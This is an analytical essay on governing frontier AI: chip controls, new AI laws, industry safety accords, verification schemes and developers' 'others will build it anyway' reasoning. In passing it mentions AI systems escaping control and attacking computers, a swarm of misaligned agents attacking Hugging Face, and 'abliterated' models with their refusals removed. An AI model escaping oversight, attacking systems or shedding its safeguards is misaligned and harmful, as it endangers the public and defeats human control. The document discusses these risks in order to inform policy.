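Enriching uranium has become much cheaper since 1945, but a nuclear bomb still needs about as much fissile material as it did decades ago. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the amount from which someone might make a bomb. By contrast, Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of training an AI model to a fixed level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

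As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to train a given model, so a limit on chips that prevents a model today will not prevent it for long unless the limit is lowered. Chips that have already reached a country also become more useful, and new controls cannot take them back.

Another great difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that a developer can give everyone a copy of a model's weights and still have them, while a country that gives away a bomb loses it. The Truth on the Market article *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that AI increasingly resembles malware rather than uranium, because it is hard to contain and easy to adapt. The comparison fits finished models well but fits the training of frontier models badly, since that training depends on advanced chips from factories in Taiwan and writing malware does not.

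AI is easier to control than nuclear technology in some ways. Many countries mine uranium, but very few companies can make the best chips. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within several years, while enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely. A government that cuts off a rival's chip supply can therefore keep it from building the most advanced models, since each new one needs more compute. The government is much less able to stop the rival from developing abilities that others' models had two years ago.

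### Is enforcement worth the cost?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that enforcing nonproliferation would take extraordinary effort. For nuclear weapons it has taken an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a bottleneck that is hard to avoid. They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck and that hostile states can match new capabilities within months. Governments would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first controlling open-weight models and access to closed ones, then licensing releases, and perhaps stopping researchers from moving abroad.

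These measures would mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could also defeat them, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared. Kapoor and Narayanan compare them with the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

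Encryption is a good comparison for weights and published methods, since both are information. It applies poorly to chips, which are physical goods. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip controls as a modest measure and don't reject them. They think such controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from the public, because open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months at most. They also accept that some mild measures, such as testing models before release, could give defenders time to prepare.

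The main reply to their objection is that a delay can be worth having even if nobody can prevent the spread. How long the delay lasts depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose controls leave a follower with only 1/r of the compute it needs for some capability, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor g every year. If the follower gets no more chips, it has to wait

t = ln r / ln g

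years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Follower's compute, as a share of what it needs | Wait if g = 3 | Wait if g = 10 | Wait if g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 15 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 1/10 | 25 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 1/100 | 50 months | 24 months | 20 months |

DeepSeek's shortage for its very large model, about fourfold on the rough sum above, corresponds to the first row. Because the delay grows logarithmically, stricter enforcement brings diminishing returns. Reducing a follower's compute tenfold delays it by 10 to 25 months, and a second tenfold reduction would be far harder but add only the same delay again. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about ever stricter enforcement, but it also suggests that moderate controls give the most value for the effort.

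The formula probably exaggerates the delay, because followers can smuggle chips, buy domestic ones or train for longer. Scarcity may also raise g. DeepSeek became known for efficient training partly because it had to work with weaker chips, and it publishes its methods, so other developers benefit. But reports that Moonshot expects to wait a year or longer between major releases if it loses its overseas chips suggest a real delay of at least six months.

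Whether a delay of some months is worthwhile depends on how people use it. Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when defences can be built. Transformer makes a stronger case for delay, arguing that if AI soon speeds up AI research, a short-term lead in compute could become permanent. Chip controls would then be far more valuable than the table implies, but a permanent lead would help only if the developers who held it were careful.

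Any delay also depends on the least cautious developer that already has the capability. Chip controls can make ten companies wait 15 months, but an eleventh can end their wait by publishing its weights.

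## Could laws or agreements bind every developer?

According to the carelessness premise, some developers will be careless and nothing will make them act responsibly. The second claim was easy to defend in 2023, when hardly any statute dealt with catastrophic harm from frontier models. By December 2026 the European Union and several American states had passed such laws, and a stronger federal bill was before Congress. These laws require the largest developers to assess their models' risks, report accidents and publish safety plans, but none requires a developer to get permission before training a model or publishing its weights.

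| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who bears the main duties | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP with yearly revenue over $500 million | $1 million per violation |
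| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same companies as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Proposed | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, in three tiers by revenue and spending | $10 million per violation per day, and prison |

### Laws already passed

The EU AI Act reaches furthest, covering anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can add models below that line. Providers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model, and order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Providers who publish a model's weights are excused from some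 of the paperwork for smaller models, but not for those above the threshold. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. That much computation would occupy 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for nearly five months, if each manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can therefore enforce frameworks that used to be voluntary, but each company still writes its own. Companies must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

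Illinois's SB 315 follows this pattern but adds outside audits, which matter because a framework that nobody checks constrains only companies that would have followed it anyway. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315 and the other two as closely related statutes.

The federal government has been trying to stop states from regulating AI. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed a bill with California's two thresholds. The White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill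 'Unfixable'* (2026). The legislator plans to reintroduce it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks and to tell the government about critical incidents, such as stolen weights or loss of control. "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a licensed outside body to assess their precautions continuously.

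The bill's strongest tool, which applies to all three tiers, is an order suspending a model's development, release or even use inside the company. The Secretary of Commerce could issue one after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on fresh evidence. Wilfully breaking an order could be punished by up to ten years in prison, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

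The standard for these outside assessments is fairly loose. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls precautions acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that test, a company that sincerely expects enormous benefits could accept a great deal of danger. The bill is stricter with developers who justify a release by its low marginal risk. It excludes information that is publicly accessible "from a source other than a foundation model", so developers apparently could not excuse a release by pointing out that a rival's open-weight model already provides the same information. But another clause counts only help with weapons that is "not publicly available", which leaves room for dispute.

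The bill's prospects have changed more than its legal status since October. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan is rewriting the bill, and Obernolte has not accepted the changes. The original would have barred states from imposing new duties of the same kind on developers, but her new outline would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). It would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

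Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several of the harsher proposals, including a ban on superintelligence, a compulsory means of shutting systems down, and criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised models. Such proposals are unlikely to become law soon because President Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

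### Who falls outside

The simplest way to escape these laws is to use less compute, and some of the strongest models may already do so. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token of data. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but models of its type use only some of them on each token, about 3 per cent in Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 and between 5 and 6 per cent in DeepSeek's V3. If K3 uses a similar share, and Moonshot trained it on the 20 trillion tokens that Huang Zhenxin seemed to describe, pretraining took between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just above the European threshold and far below the American one. Post-training and repeated use of the same data would have to raise the total at least fivefold before American rules covered K3, which ranked third in the world at its release.

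This gap will widen if the thresholds stay where they are. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider better algorithms when they review the threshold, but only lets them raise it. Raising it suits what Toner calls a frontier target, but a fixed-capability target would require lowering it.

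A revenue threshold leaves a different gap. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and sell nothing. California would not require it to write a safety framework, and the FRONTIER Act would place it in the lowest tier, although an emergency order could still stop it. Legislators set revenue thresholds to spare small companies the cost of compliance, but a new company that is in a hurry and has no reputation to lose may well be careless.

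The wording of the European law covers foreign developers, as does that of the FRONTIER Act, which applies to companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". Whether a government can enforce its law on them depends on what they have to lose. A Chinese company that sells European customers access to its model can lose those customers, but one that only posts the model's files on a website may have no office or bank account in Europe for the Commission to act against.

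Laws are least effective at binding people who retrain somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the people who uploaded the thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face have no such duties, and many of them would be hard to identify. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so on one reading a person who removes the refusals from a large enough model is a frontier developer, though few such people would file a transparency report.

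Legal remedies also do little once a model's weights are public. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights may count as a "substantial modification", which would require the developer to publish a new report. But if officials discover the danger after the release, a recall or an emergency order can only make the developer take down its own files. Officials could also press websites to remove copies, but this would hinder casual users more than determined ones.

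Governments are exempt from much of this regulation. The European law leaves out models used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. These laws therefore don't bind a careless government laboratory.

### The White House Accord and the talks with China

Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members review the results. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to have the team and the auditor in place by the end of that month. They aim to hold the first board reviews by 31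 January 2027.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the Accord has no formal means of enforcement and that its controls don't appear to apply to the wider industry. Trump called it "morally binding". The six signatories are the chip maker Nvidia and the five American developers among the nine counted earlier as near the frontier. None of the four Chinese developers signed. A public promise can still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it is already investigating several AI companies. A signatory that announced an audit and never held one would therefore risk FTC action.

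The Chinese developers answer to a government that has begun talking to Washington. In September the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the meeting mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

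None of this limits what a company may train or publish. An incident channel could still help if an AI system escaped in one country and began attacking computers in the other, since the government under attack would have less reason to think the attack was deliberate. But the channel works only if the careless developer notices the escape and tells its own government.

#### What China could do about open weights

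The Chinese government could regulate more publishers of powerful open-weight models than any Western law could, because Chinese companies make nearly all of the best ones. China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, mostly concern the content chatbots produce for the Chinese public. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment. The rules don't apply to developers that offer no service to the public in mainland China, so they largely don't cover posting weights for foreigners to download.

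If the Chinese government wanted its companies to stop publishing their best weights, as Transformer expects, it would hardly need a new law. It already has a list of technologies that companies need a licence to export, and it added some AI techniques to that list in 2020. It also has informal influence over its companies. But open weights help Chinese developers win users abroad who might not trust a service hosted in China, and Z.ai went ahead with GLM-5.3 in August after a delay of only two weeks.

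If China did impose such a limit, its motives might have little to do with other countries' safety. The limit would still be useful, because it would lengthen the time between a Chinese laboratory developing a capability and people being able to run it on their own computers. It would not recall K3 or GLM-5.3, and developers elsewhere could take over the market for open weights.

### What a binding agreement would have to check

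Governments that agreed to limit dangerous training would each want proof that the others were complying. They would have to know where advanced chips are, what they are used for, and whether companies doing permitted training have taken the agreed precautions. Compute-based proposals focus on the first two questions.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check whether developers follow rules on training AI models. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it holds in memory, a short code that identifies the weights without revealing them. The developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the fingerprints, and ask the developer for the record of the run that produced them. By repeating a small part of that run on a computer both sides trust, they could check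 that the record was genuine and that the run broke no rule.

Inspectors would not have to visit every chip. If a forbidden run used a fraction f of the declared chips, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of n chips would be

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Inspectors who sampled 50 chips would have a more than 99 per cent chance of detecting a run that used a tenth of all the chips. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a run that used one chip in a hundred, they would need to sample about 300. These figures hold only if the fingerprints are tamper-proof and all the chips are on the list. Shavit therefore also wants governments to track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can assemble a large secret stock. This is harder now that smugglers have moved many thousands of chips into China.

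Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed much stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cluster small enough to avoid monitoring would be nearly useless for a prohibited run. Enforcing these limits would require supervising a very large number of ordinary businesses and universities.

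Chip inspections can't show whether a developer tested its model honestly or kept the weights safe. Checking that requires auditors inside the company, and the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act address this part of the problem. Inspections also wouldn't catch someone who retrains a downloaded model on a handful of chips. The political obstacle is at least as large, since both rivals would have to let inspectors into their data centres. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

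### Does strict control put too much power in few hands?

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, thinks controls of this strength would be dangerous. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, he argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a printing press, because its maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it for harm. Requiring this guarantee would in effect forbid developers to release full models. Large companies and governments would then have the full models, while everybody else got limited products built on them. If AI is as powerful as the supporters of licensing believe, this would create a huge imbalance of power and attract people who want power over others. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses and leave development open.

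Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can entrench big companies and that governments can abuse it. They would require licences only for the riskiest activities, where lighter rules seem inadequate, and leave most developers alone. Supporters can add that the cost of chips already limits frontier training to a few companies, so a licence would bring some public control to a field that is already concentrated. Open-source developers worry about entrenchment, and so does Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, who has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a protective "moat".

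The answer is convincing for a frontier that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to reach. It gets weaker over time if the aim is to keep a particular ability out of most people's hands, because regulators would have to license smaller and smaller developers. Howard's objection is therefore strongest against regimes such as the institute's draft treaty and weak against reporting duties and audits for the largest companies. But his alternative, punishing harmful use, works only if the harm leaves someone to punish and a society able to punish them, and the sufficiency premise rules this out.

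### Which developers are within reach

Existing laws can reach the leading American companies and any foreign company that wants European customers enough to comply. They can make these companies disclose what they do and, in Europe, withdraw a model from sale. These powers fall well short of making developers careful, but they show that "nothing" in the carelessness premise is too strong for most developers now near the frontier.

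Better laws could bind several more developers. Emergency powers would cover a start-up with no revenue, a lower compute threshold would cover models like K3, and the Chinese government could bind Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai if it chose to. The obstacle to these measures is a lack of political will, which the November elections partly remedied in the United States.

That leaves criminals, anonymous retrainers and governments that refuse any agreement. Compute limits can keep criminals and retrainers from training a large model from scratch. Criminal law can deter people who fear prison, or let the police stop a plot they discover in time, but it does little against someone willing to die. Only other governments can restrain a government. The most dangerous thing criminals and retrainers can get will usually be a model that an identifiable company has trained and published, so rules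 that bind the company before it publishes would do more to limit the harm they can cause than any rule addressed to them.

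## If others will build it anyway, should a careful developer go ahead?

No existing law binds every developer, so a careful one has to decide what to do while others may be careless. A common argument for going ahead is that others will build dangerous AI anyway, so holding back would change nothing. A stronger version is that holding back would make things worse, because the least careful developers would then be in the lead.

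The argument rests on premises that people who use it often leave unstated:

- Timing: rivals would reach the same capability at nearly the same time.
- No acceleration: the careful developer's work does not help them get there sooner.
- Influence: a careful developer at the frontier makes the outcome safer. Only the stronger version needs this premise.

Even if the timing and no-acceleration premises are true, a careful developer adds some risk of its own. In the earlier example of nine careful developers and one careless one, the total risk was 23.5 per cent. If one careful developer drops out, the total falls to 23.1 per cent. If it stays, it can offset the 0.4 points it adds by lowering the careless developer's risk only from 20 to 19.6 per cent. But if its presence made the careless developer hurry, raising that developer's risk to 22 per cent, the total would be 25.4 per cent. On these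 invented figures, the careful developer's effect on others matters much more than the danger of its own model.

### How closely do rivals follow?

The timing premise is roughly true of any single company. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American laboratories usually trail one another by a few months at most and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If one American company stopped, the others would presumably reach the same point within months. The premise is weaker for the American companies as a group, because the delay would be longer if they all stopped.

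The timing premise also fits badly with the no-acceleration premise, because followers are close behind partly through copying the leaders' work. The better followers are at copying, the harder it is for a leader to claim that its own work makes no difference.

Amodei accepts part of this, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence leads others to race too.

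### The argument in company policy

Anthropic wrote a version of this reasoning into its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the AI governance institute GovAI, the old policy set out the protections required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. That policy applied regardless of what other developers did.

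Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which the total risk depends on what many developers do. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

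Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it recommends that developers show that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. This would probably require roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, but it does not promise to meet the industry standard if other developers do not.

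An appendix lists the cases in which competitors' conduct affects Anthropic's. "Highly capable" here means able to speed up AI research dramatically.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
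| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for the case the cat-out-of-the-bag argument predicts, in which Anthropic is not clearly ahead and at least one serious competitor is careless. The appendix contains no promise to delay in that case. The first two promises also depend on clear or strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic has no obligation to wait when it can't tell what they are doing. In April the company added that it might pause in other cases too, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it says it "would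 strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company.

People disagree about how much changed. In the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who takes significant responsibility for the new version points out that the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the insider concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that this was the company's fault. A commenter replied that if the commitment had always been conditional, Anthropic could have said so directly. The commenter seems right that the change was large. A warning that a company may rewrite its promise leaves it less freedom than an exception built into the promise, because the company has to make and defend the rewrite in public.

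OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken positions similar to Anthropic's. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

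#### Do such clauses make the argument truer?

Each such clause makes it a little more likely that others will go ahead. A company that knows its rivals' promises will lapse if somebody is careless has less reason to expect restraint from them, and so less reason to show restraint itself. The promises are also fragile because they depend on the least careful competitor. If each of four competitors had an independent 90 per cent chance of taking strong precautions, there would be only a 66 per cent chance that all four did. With eight competitors, it would be 43 per cent.

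Conditional promises can also encourage care. Anthropic has promised to match competitors that take strong precautions and let others see them, so a competitor that wants Anthropic to hold back has a reason to do both. An unconditional promise to pause gives competitors no such reason, and they could overtake the company that keeps it. But a conditional promise encourages care only if both sides can check whether the condition is met, and Anthropic says it will often lack the information to do so.

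### Does a careful leader make others more careful?

Amodei supports the influence premise with an argument he calls the "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, good practices attract talented staff whom competitors also want, and public analyses of risk help society supervise the industry. He writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

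Outsiders can't check that story, but there is one public example of a leading developer almost immediately matching a competitor's promise to take a burdensome precaution. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access to its work similar to an employee's, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. But Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not delivered all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

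A company may not need to lead the field to have this influence. Amodei says the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place. If both are right, the influence premise is a much better argument for staying near the frontier than for pushing it forward.

### Slowing down together

If no company can hold back alone, several could try to hold back together. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported growing agreement that AI might soon have to slow down, but also that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together. Promises to slow down fail because each player gains by breaking them.

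However, the companies may be in a different game. A company that fears a disaster from its own models may prefer slowing down with the others to racing ahead alone. It would then hold back if it were confident that the others would too, so proof that they were doing so would matter more than a threat of punishment. Company leaders' public statements suggest this second game, but such statements are easy to make, and the commercial rewards of leading suggest the first.

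#### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). More than 1,200 people had soon signed it. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

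The signatories did not ask for a slowdown or a pause. They reasoned that no single company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They share the timing premise but draw the opposite conclusion, that if restraint by one developer achieves little, governments should make restraint by all of them possible.

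#### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In September Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for slower progress outright. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do if it were more capable. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who can verify whether it keeps its safety commitments.
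2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then. Current models are worth studying, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Anyone who calls restraint pointless has to assume that delay has no value, and Amodei's view contradicts that.

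Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal, according to the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse but do little to prevent loss of control if companies kept using the unreleased models to build stronger ones.

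Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the commentator Dave Karpf agreed that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

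#### What Anthropic did alone

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and the security of the weights. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if its precautions aren't good enough by January, and that small-scale research continues. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving over 100 more.

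In a separate trial, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before it uses the model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The postponement shows that a leading company can exercise some restraint without waiting for the others. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, though it is short compared with the year or two he hopes for. It is not yet clear whether rivals will follow. Freedom Bunker contrasts the delay with Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but those releases came before the announcement, so they weren't a response to it.

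Some critics thought Amodei had gone too far. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objected that the regulator would be a single point of failure and that the leading companies would end up writing the rules. Others wanted to go much further. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, said AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

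Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. Only the first depends on what others will do. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would not, "others will build it anyway" is only part of his case, and Anthropic would continue even if others would not build it.

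### Is the technology inevitable?

In AI, the people who say "others will build it anyway" and the others they mean are largely the same, though the claim is often treated as a forecast about people the speaker can't influence. About nine developers were within a year of the leading model in May 2026, and each could justify going ahead by pointing to the other eight. The forecast might still be correct, but it is about choices that those companies and their governments haven't made yet.

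Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He thinks new technologies tend to develop in whatever direction is profitable, but that regulation changes what is profitable. The US government has already changed AI companies' plans. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune. But these measures only interrupted access to finished models and didn't stop anyone from training the next one.

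Gene editing is a mixed precedent. Scientists widely regarded editing the genes of human embryos for pregnancy as irresponsible, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done it and that twins had been born. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no wave of imitators followed, even though many laboratories had the equipment. Other scientists' restraint still mattered, because each additional case would have done separate harm. Restraint is harder in AI, where the profits are far larger and one failure may affect everyone.

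Powerful AI may be inevitable in the sense that it is very likely to arrive eventually, without being likely to arrive next year, in the hands of a particular company, or before anyone has worked out how to control it. A careful developer may be unable to prevent powerful AI but can still affect when and how it arrives.

### Withholding a finished model

A developer that has already trained a dangerous model faces the same argument when it decides whether to publish the weights. If determined attackers will get a similar model elsewhere, withholding the weights may mainly hurt people who would have used the model for defence. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) works this out mathematically.

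The model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal an AI model's weights, distil the model or use a foreign one. Defenders are the many people and organisations that maintain and protect computer systems, often with few resources. Opportunistic attackers are people who would do harm only if a suitable AI model were easy to get.

Commey assumes that while a developer withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time, at constant yearly rates λS and λD. For a group with rate λ, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The table uses Commey's baseline rates, which are assumptions rather than measurements.

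| Group | Rate | Average wait | Chance of a substitute after one year | Added chance of access after one year if the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | λS = 0.95 | 13 months | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | λD = 0.70 | 17 months | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points |

Commey then adds up the time each group spends with the capability, giving less weight to later years. Withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more of this time than defenders exactly when λS > λD, meaning the adversaries find substitutes faster. So withholding a model from everybody can still leave defenders further behind.

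This doesn't show that the developer should publish. Publication increases access most for opportunistic attackers, who had almost no other route, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The capability may also help attackers more than defenders. Commey compares four policies, each of which is best under some assumptions: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with almost none. The head start is best under the baseline assumptions, but publication with safeguards is best in 44 per cent of 2,048 other combinations, more than any other policy. These shares are not probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of values Commey allows. Controlled access, for example, is best in 8 per cent of combinations in the narrowest range and 32 per cent in the widest.

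#### Can defenders get there first?

A head start helps only if defenders use it in time. Suppose selected defenders receive the model τ years before everyone else and put their protections in place at a yearly rate μ. The chance that a typical defender finishes before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and before the head start ends, is

P = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

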